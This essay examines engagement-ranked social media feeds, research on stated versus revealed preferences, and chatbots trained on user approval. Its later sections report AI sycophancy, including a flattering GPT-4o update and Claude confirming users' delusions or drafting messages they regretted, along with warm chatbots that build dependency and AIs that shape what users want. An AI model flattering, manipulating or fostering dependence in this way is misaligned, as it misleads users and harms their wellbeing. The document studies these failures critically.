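People who call a danger central can mean that it is the most likely, that it needs solving first, or that it underlies the others. There is a good case for solving obedience first, because nobody's values can guide a machine that ignores them. There is also a good case that power underlies the other dangers, since a weak AI would do little harm whatever it or its owners wanted. It is hard to make either case for unsettled values. The nuclear powers never settled theirs, and a person with settled values could still order a catastrophe. But Yudkowsky also wrote that a project can fail at the last step as easily as at the first, and that most successful revolutions have gone wrong only after the revolutionaries won. If engineers do make AI obedient, what its owners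 want will matter far more than it does today.

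## Social media feeds: what people click and what they say they want

Social media feeds already give billions of people a weak version of an obedient machine. The software records what each person responds to and shows them more of it. Feeds therefore offer evidence about whether people would disown many of their present wants if they thought about them, a question that philosophers' examples could not settle.

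### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens an app such as Instagram or X (formerly Twitter), the company's software collects a pool of posts it could show. For each post, it estimates how likely that person is to like it, reply to it, share it or linger over it. In a simple version, it multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

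score of a post = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action).

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A user has a 30% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The same user has a 5% chance of liking a stranger's insult to their home town and a 6% chance of replying. The insult scores 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65 and ranks above the photo, even though the user's reply would most likely be angry.

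The industry calls all these responses engagement. According to a Stanford University news article (2026), such feeds use engagement as a stand-in for a person's interests and give replies especially heavy weight. Ziv Epstein, a researcher who studied this there, objected that platforms in effect assume "engagement equals values".

The sum includes only predictions about what the user will do in the next few seconds or minutes. It leaves out whether they will be glad they did it and what they hoped to get when they opened the app. The ranking therefore treats momentary preferences as all that a user wants, as if every user were like Frankfurt's wanton addict. Companies add other information, such as occasional surveys, but engagement still largely determines the ranking.

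### A model with two systems

One obvious reason for feeds that people regret using is that longer sessions let companies show more advertising. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that the problem would remain even if a company cared only about its users' happiness. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl.

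Their model divides the user into two decision-makers. The impulsive system reacts only to the current post. If the post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Only when a post doesn't appeal to it does the reflective system decide whether to continue or end the session. The reflective system also decides whether to open the app in the first place, based on its prediction of how the whole session will go, including the part it will not control.

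A simplified example, which is not in the paper, keeps only the impulsive system. A user opens a video app out of habit. After each video, she impulsively watches another with probability *p* and otherwise stops. Her sessions then average 1/(1 − *p*) videos, which is 2 if *p* is 0.5 and 10 if it is 0.9. Suppose each video lasts a minute and is worth only as much to her as 40 seconds of whatever she would otherwise have done. She therefore loses the equivalent of 20 seconds on every video, so raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 increases her average loss per session from 40 seconds to 200. But the company sees sessions that are five times as long and may well conclude that its videos have improved.

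The full model also gives her something to gain. While her reflective system is interested, each post is worth *v* to it on average. After each post there is a probability *q* that the interest continues, and once it ends, further posts are worth nothing. Every post costs her *W*, the value of what she could have been doing instead. Her session therefore has two parts. She is interested for 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that she has had enough, but impulse keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, and each of these costs her *W*. Adding the two parts gives

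average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If the net value would be negative, she foresees this and does not open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. The following figures apply their formulas to invented values, with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Average session (posts) | Average net value |
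|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 9 |

A company could double the average session from three posts to six by making its content interesting for longer, which would triple the user's gain, or by making it more moreish, which would wipe the gain out. Session lengths would be the same in both cases. An outsider trying to help users, such as someone writing a browser extension to re-rank their feeds, couldn't tell the two cases apart from clicks and viewing times alone either.

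The figures also show that engagement can rise for a long time and then end suddenly. Sessions get longer as *p* rises to 0.8, but at 0.9 the user sees that a visit would leave her worse off, and she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company changes only *p*, sessions are longest exactly where the user's net value falls to zero. They connect this with heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

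Appealing to impulse is not always bad, however, since a joke can be both hard to scroll past and worth reading. Suppose that a post's value rises with its moreishness, so that *v* = 2 + 2*p*, while *q* stays at 0.5 and *W* at 1. The user is then best off when *p* is 0.5, and a less moreish feed would leave out posts she enjoys. But sessions keep getting longer until *p* reaches about 0.84, where they average more than seven posts and she gains nothing. Raising engagement therefore helps her only until *p* reaches 0.5, and session lengths don't show when that point has passed.

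Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective system's preferences as what the user actually wants. Watson's objection to Frankfurt applies here, because a preference does not gain authority just because it sounds more thoughtful. Someone raised to see all amusement as idleness might regret a pleasant hour of jokes, and that hour would count as a loss in the model. The model also assumes that people can roughly predict how a session will go. If they can't, they may keep opening an app that makes them worse off, like the user in the simplified example.

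### Time that people disown

*Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019), a review of research on tools for limiting device use, cites a survey in which 64% of smartphone users felt they overused their devices and 60% wanted to change their habits. People can say this without acting on it, so the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song looked at what people would do about their phone use.

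"Digital Addiction" (2022) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. An app recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. It also let a randomly chosen group set daily limits on their own future use, though nobody paid them to do so. Over twelve weeks, people with this option spent about 22 minutes a day less on those apps than people without it, or about 16% less. The economists also paid some randomly chosen participants to cut down for three weeks. Those participants cut their use by nearly an hour a day and still used the apps somewhat less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their earlier use had been partly habit.

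Setting a limit on social media use is an action, as clicking is, but people do it to restrain a desire they expect to have later. That makes it closer to Frankfurt's second-order volition than a click is. It may not be a reflective preference, because someone can set a limit on a whim or because a friend did, but people who kept using limits for weeks had at least had time to reconsider.

From these results, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They also found that people were partly unaware of these problems, which counts against the assumption that users foresee how their sessions will go. The estimate depends on both the experiment and their economic model, and they collected the data in 2020, when the pandemic had changed how people spent their days. If the estimate is roughly right, it is fair to say that people disown many of their wants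 in this one part of life, though they would stand by most of the time they spend on social media.

### The audit of Twitter's ranking

People can also object to what their feeds show them. In a *PNAS Nexus* audit, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for users with those the same users would have seen in a newest-first feed. They published their analysis plan in advance, and Pandey and Milli point out that the experiment needed no help from Twitter, so the company had no say in how the study was run.

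The ranked tweets were more partisan than the newest-first tweets and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average tweet in the ranked feed was more partisan than about 59% of those in the newest-first feed. The ranked tweets also made users feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08. These differences are small, and ratings of single tweets cannot show whether the effects build up over months of use.

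Milli and colleagues also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Political tweets from the engagement ranking scored 0.18 standard deviations lower on this question than political tweets from the newest-first feed. So at least for politics, ranking by predicted engagement selected tweets that users said they wanted less.

The researchers then tried their own ranking, with the tweets users said they wanted at the top. It contained a smaller share of hostile political tweets than Twitter's ranking did, though the researchers warned that it might also strengthen echo chambers. They measured stated preferences, which users gave one tweet at a time with no pause for thought. Milli and colleagues had also acknowledged that users might keep preferring divisive or hostile posts "even after reflection".

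### Feeds built from what people say

In 2026 several groups published studies of feeds that rank posts by what users said they wanted. Users' statements ranged from slider settings to interview answers, and the alternatives the new feeds were tested against also varied widely.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 19 basic values drawn up by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, scored each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expressed each value. Each user had a weight between −1 and 1 for each value. The software multiplied each score by the matching weight, added up the results, and re-sorted posts from the user's own Twitter feed by the total. Engagement rankings use the same arithmetic, with predicted clicks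 in place of values.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw pairs of feeds and picked the one they thought contained more of a value they had rated highly. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and tried to recognise the feed they had made. They succeeded 63.4% of the time overall, and 72.6% of the time if they had moved only one slider.

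These figures show that people could recognise their stated values in a feed, but not that they wanted to read it, and nobody had to choose which feed to keep. Among people who could move all 19 sliders, a person's slider settings also did not closely match their questionnaire answers, with an average correlation of 0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some of that gap may be sensible, since a person can care about tradition without wanting to read about it in their feed.

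*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared the news posts that Americans aged 19 to 24 engaged with to the ones they said they wanted. Each participant first had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and respond naturally. They then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave more coins to reliable sources, but they had not engaged with reliable sources any more than with unreliable ones.

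The researchers counted a gap whenever someone engaged with a type of low-quality news and then gave it one coin or none. Of the 38 people with usable results, 34 had a gap. But one coin is hardly a rejection, because anyone who spread ten coins evenly over eight posts would have had to give most of them one each. Kim and colleagues wanted to understand the gap rather than measure how common it is, so they left out the four people without one and interviewed 20 of the rest.

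In the interviews, each participant picked one of three fictional users, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and arranged up to 15 posts into an ideal feed for that person while explaining each choice. These feeds resembled an engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, and they put more trustworthy sources near the top. They mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement ranking did, which may ease concerns about echo chambers. Four participants produced feeds with the opposite pattern. Two deliberately thought like a company trying to keep people on its site, and two wanted a trustworthy feed but did not know which sources to trust.

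The coins measured stated preferences. The interview participants did reflect, for about an hour, but on what somebody else ought to see, so their answers don't by themselves show what they would want to see.

### Interviews and reminders

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), Popowski, Wu and colleagues suggested that people fail to get the feeds they want partly because they can't describe them. The researchers asked 400 people to write a description of a feed they would like. A language model then interviewed half of them about the feed's purpose, its topics, and the tone and qualities its posts should have. The other half got written advice on the same points and revised their descriptions alone. Software built a feed from each description, using posts from Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders create feeds.

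Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed, 29% preferred the feed from their first description, and 23% had no preference. Written advice made little difference, with 33% preferring the revised feed and 28% the original. One participant had asked for news of "my community", and the interviewer learned that this meant northeast Ohio.

An earlier version of the interview had done no better than the first descriptions. In a trial with 102 participants, 40% of those interviewed preferred the interview feed and 38% preferred the original. One participant had asked for positive posts that would help them grow, but the interviewer drew out a long list of fashion preferences. That participant preferred the original feed because it had more positive posts. Before the main study, the researchers changed the interviewer's instructions and had people say how important each preference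 was. The difference between the two results suggests that more detail helps only if the feed still reflects what matters most to the person.

The interview gets closer to reflective preferences than a questionnaire does, because people had to consider purposes and cases they had overlooked. They also became harder to please, and rated even the feeds from their first descriptions lower than people who had received only written advice did. But participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them, and Popowski and colleagues accept that people partly construct their preferences during the conversation. Everything also happened in one session, so nobody knows whether participants would have stood by their answers a week later. And the rival feed was one that participants had described themselves, so the 48% doesn't measure how many would give up an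 engagement-ranked feed.

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tried to spread the reflection over time because they think reflective preferences emerge gradually, as people keep considering their goals and how they want to spend their attention. Their browser extension, also called Compass, works on YouTube Shorts, a feed of brief videos. If a user watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest a standing preference to avoid such clips. It asks about doubtful cases as they come up and sends occasional summaries of what the person has been watching. To get more of what the user has asked for, it searches for suitable videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them so that YouTube's software learns from this automated activity.

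Eight people used Compass for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Seven others had a version that let them write the same kinds of preferences on a settings page but gave no reminders. The Compass users revised their preferences an average of 11.5 times each. The comparison group made one revision in total, and one of them forgot the system existed. Videos matching what people had asked to see more of made up 49.3% of the Compass users' feeds and 20.3% of the comparison group's.

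Of these studies, Compass gave people the most chances to change their minds while using a feed. But its main result is still a match with stated preferences, even if people revised them often. Compass users rated their time as better spent than the comparison group did, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with 15 participants only a very large difference would have been. The preferences were also mostly about topics, such as the history of the Beatles, and rarely about pace or compulsive use, so someone could have watched a perfectly matched feed for longer than they wanted.

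### Are clicks more honest than answers?

A defender of engagement ranking can argue that people flatter themselves when they say what they want to see. They like to think of themselves as readers of science reporting, and they like researchers to think so too. On this view, what they watch is better evidence of what they want, because watching a video takes time they could have spent on something else, while ticking a box in a survey takes almost none. Somebody who asks for documentaries but watches street fights would then really want the street fights.

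The worry that people give flattering answers is serious. Kim and colleagues used fictional people partly to reduce this problem, but participants still had to justify their choices to an interviewer on a video call, where few people would defend conspiracy theories. Popowski and colleagues mention a related problem, which is that participants may have guessed which feed came from the interview and rated it more highly because they had worked harder on it.

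A click shows only that, at that moment, a post drew the user's attention more than the other things on the screen, which the company chose. It does not show whether the user would choose to be in that situation again. In the two-system model, users never pretend to want anything, but their behaviour still misleads a company that is trying to help them.

Some behaviour also supports what people say. The participants who set limits on their phones were acting on their complaints, and gave something up to do so. In the Compass study, the videos that people had asked for made up about half of the feed but 58.7% of viewing time. If people had asked for those videos only to look good, they would probably have skipped them. The sample is tiny, and the requested videos may have been longer, but the result is the opposite of what the defender of clicks would expect.

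Statements are not a better guide than clicks in general. The wish to be a person who watches documentaries is a second-order desire, and may be as unexamined as the fiddler's wish to want fame. Someone who reports it is sincere, but a feed that acted on it might bore her without doing her any good. Clicks are good evidence of momentary preferences, and answers are good evidence of what people are willing to say they approve of. A better test of reflective preferences would be to let people use each of two feeds for some weeks and then choose one, knowing they would have to keep it for a while. The choice would have real consequences, as a click does, but people would make it after trying both feeds and without being tempted by the next post. None of the four studies of 2026 did this.

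Even that test would only show what is best for the person who takes it. Somebody who has thought hard about politics might still choose a feed full of contempt for the other side, and this would harm the people he learned to despise too. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far any user can turn a value up or down, for example by keeping each feed within a certain range of what the whole population sees. Someone would have to decide how wide that range should be, and people with different politics would probably disagree about it.

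## Chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so it can match what that person responds to far more closely than a feed, which can only choose among posts that other people have written. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the chatbot's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

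AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Before releasing the update, OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who had seemed to like it.

### How approval becomes a training signal

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. This makes it fluent, but it may answer a question with more questions, because some web pages follow one question with another. Developers make it useful with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps.

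1. People read two or more answers to the same request and pick the one they think is better.
2. A second model, the preference model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts which one people will pick.
3. The chatbot writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write the kind that scores well.

The second step needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual one, which is that people mostly pick what is worth more to them but make random mistakes. In its simplest form, if answers A and B have scores *r*A and *r*B, then

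probability of picking A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

The formula allows for random mistakes, but it treats any consistent leaning as a sign of value. Suppose people pick a flattering answer over an equally accurate plain one 60% of the time. The preference model then gives flattery about 0.4 points. Suppose also that errors are hard to spot, so people pick an accurate answer over an inaccurate one only 55% of the time. Accuracy then gets about 0.2 points. If the points simply add up, a flattering answer that is wrong will outscore a plain one that is right, and training will push the chatbot towards the flattering one even if nobody involved prefers being misled.

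Users' approval tends to reflect their momentary preferences, because people usually judge an answer within minutes of reading it, before they have taken the advice, sent the letter or discovered the mistake. Developers now also train chatbots on examples generated from written principles. But according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), human feedback remains central, and most collections of it record short-term preferences.

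Some feedback is more considered than that. Developers often pay people to compare answers using set criteria, such as truthfulness, whereas users who click a thumbs-up button get no such instructions. Tan and colleagues point out that the paid judges are assessing whether an answer is good of its kind, not saying what they want for themselves. A judge might mark down a flattering answer that she would have enjoyed receiving.

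The GPT-4o update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already combined several signals, including whether answers were correct, safe and helpful. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who went further and called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

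OpenAI's trial before release had the same weakness as the training. It measured thumbs-up ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the chatbot, so flattery that people enjoyed would have looked like an improvement. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users in the trial liked it, a decision it later called wrong. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the incident can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

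### What users rate highly and what they regret

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar problems in ordinary use of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They wanted to know how often a conversation might leave someone with false beliefs or with value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. They call this disempowerment, and illustrate it with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly convince her that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, against her own values. Or she might ask it to write her public comment, then submit a text that misstates her view.

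The researchers sampled 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and, to protect privacy, had AI models read them. A small model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated each of the three problems in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A user who asked the chatbot whether he was a good person might count as moderate on value judgements, and one who said he trusted only its ethical guidance as severe. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

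They measured the potential for disempowerment because someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Severe potential for each of the other two problems was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

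In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others it called a partner toxic or narcissistic and told the user to leave. It also wrote romantic messages for people to send word for word and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Users had usually asked for this. Claude misled people more often by agreeing with them than by inventing facts.

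To see how users judged such conversations, the researchers used a different sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Still, if users had noticed and disliked what was happening, the ratings should have been lower.

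Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, coming back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Conversations with signs that someone had acted against their values, or adopted a value judgement that was not their own, received far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers counted regret as one of the signs. But it shows that people can approve of a script when they receive it and disown it after using it, so a rating given before they use it would record only their approval.

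Users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them mostly expressed no regret, and their conversations received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some had ended relationships or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them. Looking for harm only where users express regret would therefore find some of the messages but miss many of the delusions. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had acted on a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot.

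The researchers also checked whether training would discourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite them, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and let a standard preference model choose among them. Giving the model more answers to choose from made little difference to how often it chose a disempowering one. That is better than users' ratings would suggest, but this preference model still did little to discourage them.

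High ratings do not prove that users were acting against their own interests. Sharma and colleagues accept that people may have a lasting wish to defer to others, and that this can be reasonable, as it often is with a doctor. A man who dreads writing to his estranged brother may be glad of a script from a chatbot today and still be glad of it in ten years. The study looked at conversations one at a time, so it could not track whether users stayed glad of the help over such a period.

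### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that followed people for a month. It draws on a distinction in psychology between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in addiction a person can want a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

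The researchers made five versions of an openly available language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm ones joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user as a friend might. To make the five versions, the researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with this behaviour and added or subtracted different amounts of it. This gave them finer control than written instructions, and participants could not talk the model out of its set level of warmth.

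They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these versions and to one of two topics, either emotional and personal matters or British politics. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the relationship-seeking versions had lost some of their appeal and the others had gained some. A developer who compared them after one conversation would have overestimated the lasting appeal of the relationship-seeking versions.

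Wanting, by contrast, increased. The study measured attachment by asking participants each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. This sadness rose over the month for everyone, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions, although most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same month, participants felt less and less understood. At the end, 44% chose to say goodbye to the AI, which was optional and took extra time.

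The researchers then sorted participants by how their own liking and wanting had changed.

| | Wanted the AI more | Did not come to want it more |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it more | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liked it less | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues regard wanting the AI more while liking it less as a signal of dependency, and 23.0% of participants showed this pattern. That figure includes people who used the cold versions, and sorting people by the direction of two trends will put some of them in this group by chance. The random assignment gives a better estimate of the effect of warmth itself. There was one extra case for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Combined with the published odds ratio, this implies a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. When the conversations were also emotional, there was one extra case for every 11 people.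 Most of those who showed the pattern would therefore probably have shown it with a colder chatbot too, but an increase of this size would affect a great many people if hundreds of millions used warm ones.

Using a relationship-seeking version of the AI for a month made no detectable difference to participants' loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. Conversations with it lifted their mood immediately afterwards, but this effect shrank as the weeks passed. People who talked about emotional matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, but no worse than people who had used the AI only once.

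The most extreme version was less popular than the moderately warm one, which produced the most attachment. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models tended to be more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

Wanting in this sense is a first-order desire. Nobody asked participants whether they wanted to want the AI, so the trial doesn't show how many of the 23.0% resembled Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Someone may be sad to lose a chatbot and still judge, on reflection, that it was worth having. But participants' desire to come back grew while their enjoyment fell and their wellbeing stayed the same. This undermines a common defence of approval ratings, that people wouldn't keep coming back to something that did them no good.

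### Choices against instructions

If approval in the moment is misleading, a developer might let people write down what they want and build the chatbot to follow that. Ellis and Huang (2026) found in *Should I State or Should I Show?* that written instructions can be a worse guide than choices.

The researchers gave 267 American adults 13 pairs of lotteries with real prizes and asked which lottery in each pair they would rather play. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Finally, the researchers gave them 13 new pairs and compared their choices with the AI's predictions. An agent given only a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, and an agent given only the written instructions predicted 71%. With no information about the person, the AI was right 65% of the time.

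The difference between choices and instructions is less than half a question out of 13, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. Two well-chosen earlier choices were enough to match the instructions. People seem to have trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote instructions based on a person's choices, an agent using those instructions did almost as well as one using the choices themselves. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that predicted them better, which is not reliably better than chance.

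This result doesn't show that developers should trust behaviour over words, because the experiment scored each agent on whether it predicted what people would choose, and people may choose things they would rather not. An agent could correctly predict that the party guest in Kleinberg and colleagues' example would empty another bowl of chips, but that prediction wouldn't settle whether the agent should refill the bowl.

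The problem arises even with lotteries. Many people would take a certain $30 over an 80% chance of $40. When both chances are cut to a quarter, leaving a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $40, many of the same people switch to the $40. The standard theory of rational choice treats this as inconsistent, because both chances shrank in the same proportion. Some people would want to correct the switch if someone pointed it out, and others would stand by it. An agent that copies the switch is scored as correct in either case. In the experiment, choices had the biggest advantage over instructions for people who often made switches like this, so the agent may have copied some mistakes.

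An AI could not learn which of a person's choices are mistakes just by watching more of them. Tan and colleagues point out that, in principle, the same behaviour also fits someone who always chooses what she likes least. The AI therefore needs some assumption that does not come from the behaviour itself.

Ellis and Huang acknowledge that stated and revealed preferences may differ when people give too much weight to the present, and that a person's true preferences may then be unclear. Their lotteries involved little temptation, and nobody had to live with the results for long. Their participants also wrote their instructions alone, often briefly. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), an AI asked people why they judged examples as they did and suggested considerations they might have missed. The examples showed a software agent picking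 apples near other agents' orchards, or a self-driving car in a moral dilemma. The AI then predicted people's later judgements 9% to 12% more accurately than a version without the discussion. This is evidence that reflection helps people explain themselves, but only 30 people took part, and they gave the later judgements soon after the discussion, so the study doesn't show whether they would agree with their answers a year later.

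### When the chatbot changes what people want

All these methods depend on people already having preferences for the AI to find. Tan and colleagues argue that this is not true in general, because people build their preferences out of values and reasons, often while deciding, and those preferences change as people learn, reflect or adapt to what is available. A single score can work for a narrow task such as planning a trip, where people know roughly how to trade cost against comfort, but it is a poor target for an assistant that someone uses for years.

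An assistant that aims at what the person would want if better informed solves only part of the problem. Someone who takes up religion or becomes a parent may come to care about different things without having been wrong before. The assistant then has to serve either the earlier preferences or the later ones, and more information won't settle the choice.

They propose that an assistant should live up to an ideal of good assistance instead of trying to satisfy preferences. It would admit that it is unsure what someone wants, leave hard choices to them, and let their values change without manipulating them. It would also put their values ahead of an immediate request when the two conflict, and respect other people's interests. People think about good doctors and teachers this way, and current training already moves in this direction when paid judges assess whether an answer is truthful or harmless.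 But an assistant that puts someone's values ahead of their request still has to decide what those values are.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that if the only test of an AI is whether it satisfies the preferences people express, the test can't distinguish an AI that respects people from one that gets its way by shaping what they want. For example, two chatbots might each be rated nine out of ten by their user after a year. One gave its user the short factual answers he had always wanted. The other's user had also wanted short answers, but it kept offering her companionship until she came to want it. The second chatbot did badly by its user's original preferences, but its rating doesn't show this.

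The month-long trial found a small effect of this kind. People who had used relationship-seeking versions ended up more interested in future AI companionship than those who had used the colder ones, by about 6 points out of 100. A single conversation had no such effect.

To deal with this, Kanwal and Tran treat a person's preferences as changing over time, partly because of what the AI does. One of their conditions is reflective endorsement, which means that the person, looking back at the end, would not much prefer that things had gone differently. The messages that people regretted sending would fail this condition. If it were the only condition, the second chatbot would pass, because the user looks back with preferences that the chatbot helped to form. The willing addict would also pass.

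They therefore add a limit on influence. At each point in time, the AI's designers would estimate how far a person's preferences had moved from where they would have been without the AI, or with some other comparison, and keep the total within a budget *B*:

Σ (distance between preferences with the AI and preferences in the comparison case) ≤ *B*.

Kanwal and Tran would also limit how fast preferences could change. For a tutoring program, the fair comparison might be a human teacher, since education is supposed to change what people care about. Someone has to choose the comparison and the size of the budget, and nobody can yet measure preferences well enough to apply the formula. Kanwal and Tran offer it as a sketch and accept that some preferences, such as those that come from addiction, may be worth changing.

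Carroll and others proposed a simpler rule, which allows only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing, whatever the person comes to prefer. One objection is that the rule would probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations, since an assistant can hardly answer a question without influencing someone.

### What the developers promise

Developers have begun to write reflective preferences into their rules. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and is used in training. Claude is supposed to care about users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid flattering them or encouraging them to depend on it when this isn't good for them. Reliance is acceptable if the person would "endorse" it "on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write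 it, so Claude can provide it unless they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution also warns against being paternalistic or preachy.

OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as a formal framework for how its models behave. The Spec tells models not to be sycophantic and, since October 2025, to respect users' ties to other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot. That rule specifies one kind of reliance to avoid, whereas Anthropic's rule depends on what reliance each user would endorse.

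There is little evidence that models comply, and some evidence that they have not. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Afterwards the company added tests for sycophancy and promised to hold back models that behaved badly, even if users liked them. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it also released prompts that outsiders can use to check its models. Such checks can detect flattery in test conversations, but not whether users are glad months later that they relied on the model.

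The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations dates from the month before Anthropic published the constitution, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a test. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose during 2025, for reasons the researchers could not determine. They have published their classification prompts, so Anthropic could repeat the study and see whether the rates have fallen. A fall would need careful interpretation, though. Sharma and colleagues found that the AI grading answers in their preference-model test sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". A company that trained a chatbot against that grader might mostly teach the chatbot to add such phrases.

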